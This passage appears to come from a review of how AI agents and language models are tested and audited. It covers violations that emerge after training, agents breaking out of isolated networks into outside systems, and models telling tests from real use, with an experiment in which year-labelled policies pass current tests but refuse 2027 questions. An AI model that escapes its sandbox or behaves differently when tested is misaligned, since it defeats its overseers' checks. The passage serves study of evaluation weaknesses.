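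Some violations appeared in tasks where the original model had shown none. On the task with the outside service, this comparison used 36 attempts in nine cases. By the formula from the audit trial, 36 attempts without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of 8%, even if the attempts are independent. Shen also chose these nine cases because they showed no violations, which weakens the evidence further. Training may therefore have made a rare behavior more common instead of creating a new one. Either way, a developer who checks a model before its final round of training would need to check it again afterwards.

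This kind of check examines what the agent did, whereas reading a tree can suggest what it will do in a situation that has never come up. The check also covers only the rules that someone has turned into code. Shen cites OpenAI agents that broke out of their isolated network and into outside systems, including Hugging Face's, while looking for solutions to their tasks. Even when a boundary is clear, the designers may not anticipate the combination of steps an agent could use to cross it.

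Another weakness of tests is that language models may be able to recognize them. Barzdukas and colleagues point to extensive evidence that the most capable models can distinguish artificial tests from real use. One of their experiments shows how this could make repeated testing misleading. They labelled questions with years and trained a model to imitate three policies, which answer questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refuse later ones. Further training on 2025 questions made the 2025 policy dominant, and training on 2026 questions then made the 2026 policy dominant. Each time, accuracy improved on the latest year but stayed at zero for 2027. A developer who always tested on current questions would see a good score after every update.

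Changing the label to 2027 would expose this fault, but someone would first have to suspect that the year mattered. A readable policy would help most here, but language models have only partial substitutes for one. In the experiment with Alice and Bob, the name at the start of the answer works as a readable step. Barzdukas and colleagues tested it by writing the name themselves and letting the model continue. After "I am Alice", the model answered the questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, so the name controlled what followed. An agent's written reasoning might allow similar tests, but it may leave out the cue that determines the agent's behaviour.

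The alternative is to look for concepts inside the network, as Hilton and colleagues did in CoinRun. Their coin feature did not reveal that the agent ran past coins, so finding a sensible concept inside a model is weak evidence that the model acts on it. The models with year labels would be a good test of such methods. An auditor who didn't know about the labels would have to find out from the network's internal activity that the year determines whether the model answers, and then predict the refusals in 2027.
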